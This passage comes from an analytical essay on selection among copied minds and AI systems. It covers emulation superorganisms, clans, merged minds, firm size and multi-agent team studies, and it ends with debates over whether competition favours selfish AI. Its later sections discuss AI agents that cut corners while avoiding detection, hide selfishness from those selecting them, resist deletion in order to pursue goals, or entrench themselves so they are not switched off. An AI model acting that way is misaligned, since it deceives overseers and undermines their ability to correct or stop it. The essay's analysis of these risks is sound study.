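| 1.10 | −0.10 | 0 | Only the better lineage can pay its way |

The 10% advantage hardly matters while computing is cheap, but once the rent passes 1.00, it determines which lineage survives, because the weaker one can no longer cover the rent from its earnings. At a rent of 1.10, a member of the weaker lineage with savings worth 100 hours of earnings could keep running for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Since accepting deletion could raise output by much more than 10%, Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

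The rent reaches 1.10 only if copies of the better lineage bid against one another. A copy that cares mainly about itself would rather run for a tiny profit than not run, so such copies would bid the rent up until the profit went to the hardware owners. Copies with a shared aim could stop bidding just above 1.00, which is more than the weaker lineage can pay. With a million computers, they would keep almost 100,000 per hour and could spend it on further experiments. But the hardware owners might hold out for a higher price if they realised that only one lineage could still afford to rent.

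Shulman argues that an improved emulation that copied itself without limit would drive wages down to subsistence and capture little of the improvement's value. Software companies use patents and copyright to prevent unlicensed copying, but emulation labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does now, so the temptation to pirate it would be far greater. Members of a superorganism could refrain from excess copying without being forced to by a court.

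The example assumes nearly perfect competition. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall only to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. If the rent stays at 0.25, the two lineages have 0.75 and 0.85 left over, a difference of 13%. The weaker one would then lose share gradually and might have time to imitate its rival.

Rivals cannot outbid agents who own their hardware, because those agents don't have to rent it. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on the hardware itself, so this example assumes that each costs 0.55 of the 1.10. An owner from the weaker lineage who works pays 0.55 for energy and keeps 0.45. It would do slightly better by renting out its computer to the better lineage for 0.55, but nobody can force it to. It could even stop working, rent out the computer half of the time, and use that income to buy energy for itself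 during the other half. This ignores wear, which would force the owner to save for a replacement.

Owners of other assets could survive by running slowly, since the cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. In an example from Slate Star Codex, running at normal speed costs $100 a year and an emulation has only $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs 10 cents a year, which it could earn indefinitely by putting its $10 in a bond paying 1%. It would experience about a week every twenty years. Such an emulation depends heavily on a stable society. If the institutions that protect its property have a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, they will last 1,000 years on average, which the emulation would experience as one year.

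Ownership therefore protects against extinction better than against a falling share. Copies of the better lineage would still do most of the work and make up most of the population. Hanson expects the same for biological humans, who would earn no wages but get rich quickly from their investments, even as their share of total wealth fell.

### Rival states and the war example

A country could try to prevent this outcome by regulating copying. Shulman replies that the economic cost would weaken it relative to other countries, and that the difference could become decisive within months if economies doubled every few weeks. If one of two equal economies doubled every four weeks and the other every five, the first would be six times as large after a year. Other countries might then abandon their own rules, or the leading power might disarm them.

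Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. A first strike by either would destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each self-concerned individual would therefore face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked. The superorganisms could replace their losses on new hardware, partly using the spoils of war, and Shulman thinks they would regard losing 90% of their members as no worse than everyday deletion. If their economy doubled every month, they would recover from a tenth of their former size in a little over three months.

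In this example, the superorganisms can recover quickly only if their saved files and enough of their factories survive the retaliation. If self-concerned emulations also kept backups in safe places, and thought of a restored backup as themselves, they might fear the attack no more than the superorganisms do. A third power could also attack during the months of recovery. Hanson points out that emulations would still fear war's destruction even if they did not fear death. Threatening a superorganism's computers and factories could therefore deter it even if threatening its members' lives would not.

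### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He disputes two arguments he finds in Shulman's paper. The first is that evolution generally favours superorganisms because the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks. The second is that, for emulations in particular, the benefits are unusually large and the drawbacks unusually small.

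He counters the general argument by observing that loyalty tends to be stronger on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a family do, and a team or firm shares them more fully than a nation does. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of resources. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly, for example because they don't know what the others are doing.

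Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that every part of a large mind could easily store. He doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a mind in this way. But Shulman's method copies the whole mind, so it does not require separating them. The difficulty of separating values matters only when copies learn different things and someone has to check whether their loyalties have changed.

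The comparison with firms and nations may also underestimate how well copies could work together, because a group could reset its copies to an earlier state, which a firm cannot do with its employees. Animal bodies keep trillions of cells working for one organism partly because each body starts again from a single cell. But those cells follow a largely inherited programme, whereas copies may have to learn specialised work that a reset could erase.

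Hanson's objection about learning is harder to answer. He argues that innovation will suffer if one central emulation does the learning and its copies exist only briefly. Copies adapt to their different tasks, and there may be no easy way to combine everything they have learned in one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A long-lived worker can also overtake a copy that is always fresh but never learns. If experience raises output by 10% a year, it makes up for a twofold saving in a little over seven years.

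Shulman's text allows for part of this, because a lineage can save a new version whenever a copy has learned something useful. It could keep a library of specialists, all descended from one original, and make short-lived copies of each. Every specialist would need its own loyalty tests. If these take 10,000 hours of computing and the specialist's copies then do a million hours of work, testing adds 1% to the computing time. If there are only 20,000 hours of such work, it adds 50%. Superorganisms would therefore have their greatest advantage in common jobs and their smallest in rare or fast-changing ones.

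Hanson also doubts that a lineage could make its members much more loyal without making them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. Shulman has no direct answer, but his training experiments would at least measure the loss. They might also find versions that lose little, as he expects them to find versions with better skills.

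Hanson thinks most of the gains need no superorganism. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people cooperate without sharing values, and farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land. Emulations could also agree to the terms of a copy's life before creating it, including that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Selection would favour minds that accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks this would take much less change than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one mind would cost little more.

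Contracts can replace shared aims only where someone enforces them. Shulman's cases include political action, war and the piracy of minds, where there may be no court that both sides obey. A copy that agreed to be switched off after a task might also change its mind as the time approached, so someone would have to be ready to do it by force. Hanson's reply is therefore strongest for ordinary business in a well-governed city and weakest for relations between hostile powers.

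Finally, Hanson argues that even if sharing values more widely is advantageous, this implies only that groups will be somewhat larger than they are now, and he sees no reason for one group to span the world. In a note added later the same day, he accepts that all workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little better.

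This objection applies to only part of Shulman's argument. From market competition, he predicts that superorganisms "of one sort or another" will make up most of the population, which is compatible with thousands of them. His argument for a singleton is a separate step, in which several superorganisms use copies to enforce treaties with one another. The remaining disagreement is about size, and neither author estimates the costs that would settle it.

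### Lineages in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's own forecast also gives a large role to lineages, which he calls "clans". He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each descended from a single human. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he tells Horgan that most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. Competition would select for people who work extremely hard and enjoy it. The economy might double every month, so the era could last only a year or two, though it would seem like millennia to fast emulations.

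At any one time, most emulations would be "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. According to the book's *Introduction*, they would see ending as a choice about whether to remember the task, not as death. Hanson and Shulman therefore agree that copies will commonly accept deletion, but they disagree about whether this would make a lineage act as one. A spur ends because it agreed to the job, and its clan resembles a family business more than an ant colony. But Shulman says the reason for a member's willingness does not matter, so he could count such a clan as a superorganism if the work served aims its members shared.

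Copies would trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. A clan would raise money, negotiate wages and take part in politics as a unit. It would be legally liable for its members' actions, so it would have a reason to police them. It could also advise each member from the experience of millions of similar copies. Slate Star Codex describes an arrangement for old age in which thousands of copies pool their savings, and on retirement one copy chosen at random survives while the rest disappear. As with the Hutterites' lottery, nobody can gain by arranging a better place in advance.

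Clans would share their members' loyalty with work teams. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and in many jobs teammates would also end or retire together and socialise mostly with each other. He thinks most emulations, secure in belonging to their clan, would put more effort into identifying with their job and team. If a team draws its members from several clans, each member is copied or ended along with unrelated teammates rather than with its own copies elsewhere. Selection would then favour emulations that help their team even when this somewhat harms their clan. The strongest collectives might resemble a cell and its mitochondria, which are unrelated partners that reproduce together, more than a colony of relatives.

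Hanson also thinks that favouritism within a clan of copies would do more harm than nepotism does today, and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate firms and cities and waste a great deal on lobbying. He discusses stronger global governance only briefly, as a variation on his main scenario.

The scenario assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and Hanson does not claim to be very certain of it. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% allowing for the chance that they do not.

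### Merged minds

If minds could merge, copies that had learned different things could pool their knowledge, which would weaken Hanson's objection about learning. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes connecting two or more brains so that whatever one can consciously recall, the others can too. Its model is the human brain, in which 200 to 250 million nerve fibres link the two halves, and cutting them leaves two separate minds. By comparison, an implant that let a person control a robotic hand in 2006 had 96 electrodes. For two emulations on one computer, though, connecting their neurons would be a programming problem.

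Merging could combine knowledge in ways that conversation cannot. An economist and a physicist might each have half the knowledge needed to notice a connection between their fields, but not know what to ask each other. Merging could also prevent free-riding, because the members' separate aims would become the group's aim. Sotala and Valpola compare merging to an alliance that neither side can betray. A mind that wants to promote Finland's economic interests might merge with one that wants to promote Sweden's, since the merged mind could pursue both goals.

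The partners would have to trust each other before they merged. An enemy could build a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. Two honest minds could also misjudge how much they agree. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether minds can share skills and memories without also sharing values. If they can't, a copy that takes on a colleague's experience may also take on its changed loyalties, and the lineage would again have to test every version.

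Sotala and Valpola expect selection to favour minds that do not care about preserving a separate identity, if merging makes them more productive. Very small advantages could be enough. If the best worker in a profession is 0.1% better than the second best and agrees to unlimited copying, every employer might choose the best worker, who could end up with millions of times as many copies as the second best.

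That calculation assumes that employers can detect a 0.1% difference. If a worker's output varies randomly by 10% from hour to hour, employers would need about 80,000 hours of work from each candidate to be reasonably sure. One worker would take nine years without a break to supply that, but 80,000 copies could do it in an hour. Copying therefore lets employers detect advantages that random variation would hide over an ordinary career. The calculation also assumes that the same mind is best at every job in the profession, which is less likely.

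A fully merged mind would be a new and larger individual, with no separate members to sacrifice themselves. Sotala and Valpola do not know whether such a mind could be split again. If it could not, merged minds might accumulate even if they competed no better than separate ones. Collectives can accumulate this way in biology when their members lose the ability to live alone. If minds merged less completely, they might trade memories as freely as bacteria trade genes. Basic preferences would then distinguish one mind from another and become the unit of selection.

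### AI systems that are not emulations

*The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Other AI has since advanced much faster than this assumption suggests, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Shulman's argument does not depend on whether emulations or other AI come first. In the talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied it to any intelligent software that could replace human workers and be copied cheaply.

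The premises about copying, saved states and rent apply directly to AI systems. An AI system needs hardware, and one that earns 1.10 per hour of computing can outbid one that earns 1.00. The gain from rested copies mostly disappears because an AI system doesn't need sleep, but returning to a saved state would still remove changes that had built up since the save.

It may be easier to get AI systems than emulations to accept deletion. Hanson told Horgan that programmers can write a program's desires into it explicitly, whereas emulations inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" of evolution. That is true of programs that people write line by line, but developers shape today's neural networks through training and cannot simply write in a set of values or reliably read one out. Hanson's doubts about separating values from the rest of a mind therefore apply to these systems too. Even a system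 with no fear of death might resist deletion if continuing to run would help it achieve some other goal.

Hanson's objection about lost learning is weaker for AI systems than for emulations. Developers can collect records of what many copies did and train the next version on all of them, without merging any brains. But the training may change the new version's values, so developers would have to repeat the loyalty tests on each version.

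Shulman's premise about self-limited copying fits today's AI systems least well. Companies own these systems, decide how many copies to run and keep the revenue. A company can prevent its copies from bidding against one another by controlling the files and accounts, whatever the copies' aims. Shared aims among the copies would matter much more if AI systems came to control their own money and hardware.

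## How large could a collective of engineered minds usefully grow?

Hanson accepted that copying could make groups larger but saw no reason for one group to span the world. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase studied what limits the size of companies. Using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a seller, agree on a price and write a contract. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction instead, but managers direct work less well as the firm takes on more of it. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

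Suppose that organising the $n$th task inside a firm costs $1 + 0.01n$, while buying any task outside costs 3. The two costs are equal at 200 tasks, so the firm stops growing there. If internal costs rose a tenth as fast, the firm would grow to 2,000 tasks. If the cost of buying outside fell to 1.2 instead, it would shrink to 20. If both happened, it would stay at 200. Cheaper coordination can therefore make collectives larger or smaller, depending on whether it lowers the cost of organising tasks internally by more or less than the cost of buying them outside.

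Copying minds would change both sides of Coase's balance:

| | Work inside one collective | Work bought from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Finding workers | One trained mind can fill every vacancy | Software can compare thousands of sellers in seconds |
| Trust | Copies start with the same aims | A buyer can test a copy before hiring it |
| Secrets | One owner controls the files | A client might steal the mind it hires |
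| Learning | The group can pool every copy's records | Sellers may keep what they learn to themselves |

### Shared aims and larger firms

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of work people can, will favor larger organizations. In many industries, larger producers already have lower costs per unit, for example because they spread a fixed cost over more customers. Human firms stop growing anyway, because their coordination costs rise faster than their headcount. Dai attributes most of these costs to conflicting aims. Owners pay for monitoring and audits, employees spend effort on looking good, and people withhold information that would weaken their position. If every worker were an AGI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of these costs would disappear.

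Larger firms could also avoid charging a profit margin twice. Suppose one monopolist makes engines at a cost of 2 each, another builds them into machines at no further cost, and customers buy $10 - p$ machines at a price of $p$. The engine maker earns most by charging 6 per engine. The machine maker then charges 8 per machine, and they sell two machines for a joint profit of 12. If they merged, they would charge 6 per machine, sell four and earn 16. Human monopolies could make the same gain by merging, but internal conflict in the larger company might use it up.

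Carried to its limit, this reasoning implies that an economy would be most efficient if copies of one AGI ran everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that some countries will foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AGI's control.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, named two problems that shared aims would not solve. The first was communication. In his experience of large companies, his aims did not conflict with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex to understand easily. The second was the loss of competition between suppliers. Dai had suggested running each division almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordinating them is worthwhile. Shah worried that each division might become the only supplier of its product, leaving the firm with no alternative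 if the division was inefficient. Dai answered that divisions could keep separate accounts, so that the firm could close one whose losses outweighed its value to the rest.

Shah came to agree that conflicting aims cause most of the trouble in firms. Dai remained somewhat unsure because of Hanson's point that shared values do not guarantee good coordination.

Dai also expects collectives of AGIs to outgrow Shulman's superorganisms of emulations. A lineage that gave each job to the emulation best at it would end up with many different minds with different values. Copies of one AGI could probably specialise and still share the same values. This assumes that training a copy for a speciality would not change its values.

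Shah questioned whether efficiency would decide the competition between countries, since an inefficient country does not usually vanish. Dai replied that such a country would survive but control a falling share of resources, which is the milder of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. As a precedent for countries imitating their rivals, Dai pointed out that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He admitted that the episode was also a warning against predicting the future from economic theory.

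In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how clever each AI worker will be and overlook the collective advantages of workers that can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". (To distil a model is to train a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it.) Copying would make very expensive training worthwhile, because training one outstanding engineer for $10 million costs $100 per copy if there are 100,000 copies. *AGIs as collectives* adds that copies doing research would work more efficiently if they shared what they learned, so even a developer who trained a single AGI would probably end up running a connected group.

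Patel does not conclude that one firm must absorb the whole economy. A firm learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are working, and a very large firm could follow a bad plan for a long time before losses forced it to stop.

### Copying whole firms

Patel took this point about outside feedback from *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen also argues that firms evolve only weakly under competition because they cannot copy themselves faithfully. A successful firm can write down its procedures, but much of its success depends on the skills and habits of particular people, and a new branch has to hire different people.

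Faithful copying could greatly strengthen selection. If the firms that found new branches are 10% more productive than average, and branches inherit a fifth of that advantage, average productivity rises by 2% in each round of founding and by 22% after ten rounds. If branches inherit 99% of the advantage, average productivity rises by 9.9% a round and by 157% after ten. This assumes that firms keep differing by as much as they did at the start. A firm made of software would have to create those differences deliberately. It would also pass on its mistakes to every branch, and a thief who obtained its files could found an equally good rival.

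Faithful copying does not by itself favour large firms. A successful firm could use it to add divisions, or to found a thousand independent companies that competed with one another. In the second case, selection among collectives would become stronger while each stayed the same size.

### Cheaper markets and smaller units

Coase's comparison can also favour smaller units. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for people to make markets much cheaper to use. The agents could also make it cheaper to check identities and enforce contracts. A firm that now employs lawyers or designers because hiring them for each job is troublesome could then buy their work as needed. But the agents could also create new costs. They might flood sellers with enquiries, since asking takes them almost no effort, and sellers might make their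 prices harder to compare.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the effect of AI agents on firms as an open question and asks what institutions markets of such agents would need. Easy negotiation is not enough to make these markets work if an agent can take payment and disappear, or if its owner can deny responsibility for it. Courts would need a way to connect each agent to someone who could pay damages. A collective that did the work itself could manage without such courts, so weak institutions favour larger collectives.

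Separate AI systems may also be easier to build. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, has proposed that AI will develop as many services, each built for a particular task, rather than as one general agent. Dai thinks conflicts of interest between these services would eventually give a single agent an advantage. Shah agreed that such conflicts were likely, but thought the services looked more technically feasible.

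The efficient unit could even be smaller than a mind. Bostrom imagines emulations that buy in their mental faculties. An emulation that seldom does accounts rents an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module, and finally an executive module that examines its goals and runs its life. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which puts pressure on the others to conform. Eventually, there may be no unit left that resembles a human mind.

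Bostrom adds that the modules may not fit together. A mathematics module might work well only with a particular language module, and both might have to suit the same executive module. With 20 kinds of module, a common standard requires 20 adaptations, while fitting each pair separately requires 190. If standards failed, the best unit might still be a bundle of faculties about the size of a human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be efficient only under the constraints of human brains. Software could copy modules at will and send far more information between them. The best unit could then be a single module, a vast colony of modules, or a bundle as complex as a human mind but built quite differently.

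If modules came together for one task and then separated, the combination would leave no descendants. Selection would act on the modules and the standards that connected them, and would favor neither individual minds nor lasting collectives.

### Teams of AI agents against single agents

Developers already have to choose between one AI agent and several. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and checking the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams, mostly of three or four, on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

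The teams used four designs. In the independent design, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the decentralised design, agents debated until they agreed. The hybrid design combined a leader with some direct discussion between agents. The last two columns of the table show the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

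| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

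The average over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but results clearly depended on how well the task could be divided. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third studies operations, and a leader can then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft requires steps in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three steps. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and spent much of its budget on messages.

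Coordination took extra turns even when it helped. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which implies about 157 turns for a team of ten. A thousand agents would take some 400,000 turns, or 400 each, but the curve is a poor guide at that size because it was fitted to a few small teams with different designs. In a separate test of teams of up to nine, one Google model did best with seven agents, while a stronger one gained little beyond five.

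These results count against the strongest reading of Dai's argument. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, with no careers to protect or pay to bargain over, but they still lost time to duplicated work and misunderstandings. An agent can share its teammates' aims without knowing what they have just found out. Teams whose agents reviewed one another's work did make 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made slightly more.

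Mixing models did not generally help. On the web tasks, centralised teams that combined different models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Most of these mixtures replaced a strong model with a weak one, so they are weak evidence about the effect of diversity itself. But a team of GPT-5 workers led by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both strong models, scored 20 points lower than its comparison team. Decentralised mixtures scored two points higher on average.

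Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical evidence for this is weak, because the term that represents it in their model is no longer significant after accounting for similarity among results from the same set of tasks ($p = 0.105$). The rule is also no reason to expect better models to make teams useless. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models, on the web tasks only. The best team design raised GPT-5.2's score only from 45% to 48%, but raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%.

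Several studies from 2026 also find that the advantage of teams shrinks or disappears when single agents get equal resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested models from three families and five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With the same limit on reasoning text, single agents matched or beat the teams unless their ability to use the information in front of them was impaired. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) found that a team scored 0.015 higher than one agent with the same number of model calls, a difference well within chance. When the team used two to three times as much computing, it only tied with the single agent.

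In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that design their own teams with one model that answered each question five times and took the majority answer. The simpler method was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams helped the two strongest models. The single model is arguably a group of five copies that vote without talking to one another, so the comparison may be evidence against elaborate organisation more than against using many copies.

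Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote financial problems that divide neatly by investor, but the self-designed teams still did worse than majority voting. An expert-designed team, in which ordinary code assigned the work and compared the results, gave better value than voting with every model tested except the older GPT-4o. Teams can therefore benefit from a divisible task, but only if the work is divided correctly.

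Larger teams have had less testing. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. The total number of tokens (units of text) processed rose with every increase in team size, although the number per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. A team of eight is therefore less efficient than one agent if both build the same shop. Wu and colleagues also tried organising agents under a coordinator and limiting their contact with one another. This kept quality and token use close to those of existing systems but took longer.

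A firm would judge an extra agent as it judges an extra employee. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison, between what one more agent adds and what it costs. For a single job, let $s$ be the fraction that has to happen in sequence and let each agent add a delay $k$ for coordination. If one agent working alone takes one unit of time, $n$ agents take

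$$T(n) = s + \frac{1-s}{n} + kn,$$

which is shortest when $n = \sqrt{(1-s)/k}$. If a tenth of the job is sequential and each agent adds a delay of 0.0001, the best team has 95 agents and finishes 8.4 times as fast as one agent. If coordination becomes a hundred times cheaper, the best team has 949 agents but finishes only 9.8 times as fast. No team could do better than ten times.

The limit applies to each job separately. A collective could run a million jobs at once if the jobs depended little on one another, as in Dai's loosely connected divisions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to organise a piece of work than about how many minds one owner could control. They also involved short tasks, small teams and mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and the agents communicated in written language. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might later exchange their internal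 states directly, which could make coordination much more efficient.

### Distance and delay

Even if messages took fewer resources to send, they would still take time to arrive, and the wait matters more to a faster mind. To a mind running a million times faster than a human mind, a one-second exchange would feel like 11.6 days.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question to the far side of the Earth and its answer take at least 0.2 seconds. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience this as 2.3 days. To get an answer within what felt like one second, it could consult only minds within about 100 metres. At a thousand times human speed, an exchange across the planet would feel like a little over three minutes.

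How much this delay matters depends on how often members need to consult one another. If the fast mind had to stop after every hour of experienced work and wait for instructions from the other side of the world, it would spend less than 2% of its time working. If it stopped only once every experienced year, it would lose less than 1% of its time. A collective of very fast minds could therefore cover a planet, but only if each site made most decisions for itself. Between stars, a single exchange would take years even by human clocks.

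A collective could also run its members more slowly. With about the same computing power, it could replace one fast mind with a thousand copies at a thousandth of the speed, and each exchange would seem a thousand times shorter to them. This would work well for jobs that divide easily. But on a long chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last, a rival with one fast mind would finish far sooner.

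Human organisations have coped with long communication delays by letting people on the spot decide. The East India Company ruled much of India in the eighteenth century while letters to London took months, and many of its officials used their freedom to enrich themselves. Copies with shared aims would have less reason to do that, but two distant sites could still commit to incompatible plans before either heard from the other.

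## Are today's AI systems under selection, and at what level?

Developers run some AI models in large numbers and retire others. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, training data and sometimes trained networks. This meets Lewontin's three conditions, so AI systems are already under selection in the loose sense that also covers car designs and web browsers. Researchers disagree about which traits selection will favour, and have paid less attention to whether it acts on single systems or on groups.

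### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce selfish AI systems even if most developers don't want them. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that hand over fewer. They will also set different limits on their systems. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the second agent has more ways to make a profit, so its owner will tend to do better and others will copy it. An agent can also spread by merely appearing useful, or by making a business so dependent on it that nobody dares to switch it off.

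Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A worker bee that dies defending its hive also counts as selfish, because its relatives carry much of the same information. A superorganism of AI copies that die for one another could therefore be as selfish as a system acting alone, so the argument leaves open whether selection would favour individuals or collectives.

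Hendrycks does expect AI systems to side with one another against people. He reasons that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI, so kin selection would make AI systems favour their own kind. Groups made only of AI would also outcompete mixed groups once humans had nothing to add. (He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, but his conclusion does not depend on this.)

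This argument treats all AI systems as one family, but relatedness is measured against the average member of the population. If AI systems compete mainly with other AI systems, their average relatedness to these rivals is about zero, and only copies or close variants of the same model are kin. The argument therefore supports loyalty within a lineage better than it supports an alliance of all AI systems against humans. Hendrycks also doubts that a successful lineage would consist of exact copies, because a rival that found a weakness in one would have found it in all of them.

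### Are people breeding AI systems?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems qualify, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. The traits that spread in a domesticated population will be the ones people choose. Those traits can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

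Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He argues that people who select AI systems under competition have little real choice, because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development can be described as natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because people use it for so many purposes and engineers understand it less well.

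How often selfish behaviour gets caught would decide much of this dispute. Suppose that agents that cut corners win 5% more business than honest ones, and that owners make copies of agents in proportion to the business they win. Suppose also that, in each generation, owners catch some fraction $d$ of the corner-cutters and discard them without copying them. Corner-cutting spreads if

$$1.05\,(1-d) > 1,$$

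which requires $d$ to be below about 4.8%. If owners catch 10%, the trait declines. If they catch 2%, it rises from 1% of the population to half in about 160 generations. Everyone can see a plane crash, so $d$ is high for airlines. Nobody has measured it for AI agents in general, and it probably varies greatly between tasks.

An agent that knew how people were selecting could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because an agent has a reason to hide selfishness only if it is already selfish. This is a good reply to the claim that selection for docility creates selfishness from nothing. The reply is weaker if training produces some selfishness for other reasons, because selection could then remove the visible cases and leave the hidden ones.

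### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, is a small-scale example of an ecosystem scenario. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

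Boudry published a commentary in PNAS in July 2026 and made the same case at greater length in an essay. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and want to ban the release of self-replicating AI. They disagree about whether current practice is close to that danger and whether breeding of AI by people is a reliable defence against it.

One disagreement concerns models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that thousands of users copying and altering such models look more like an ecology than like animal husbandry. Even if a developer selects for docility, platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* replies that having many breeders is normal. Boudry argues there that thousands of farmers, often without a plan, bred the medieval varieties of crops, and that users with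 different tastes should likewise produce many kinds of AI rather than one dominant kind. This reply works less well for traits that nearly all users want, such as low cost, because their separate choices then select for the same trait.

They also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to control, whereas breeding AI for cognitive ability closes the gap in ability that lets people control it. Boudry points to chess programs, which have long outplayed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess doesn't enable a program to deal with people or other software, so the example is weak evidence about agents that people select for those abilities.

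In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but ten million uses after release would produce about 100. In a second essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that farmers also bred animals for millennia by appearance and behaviour alone. That is true, but he and Friederich had themselves noted that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

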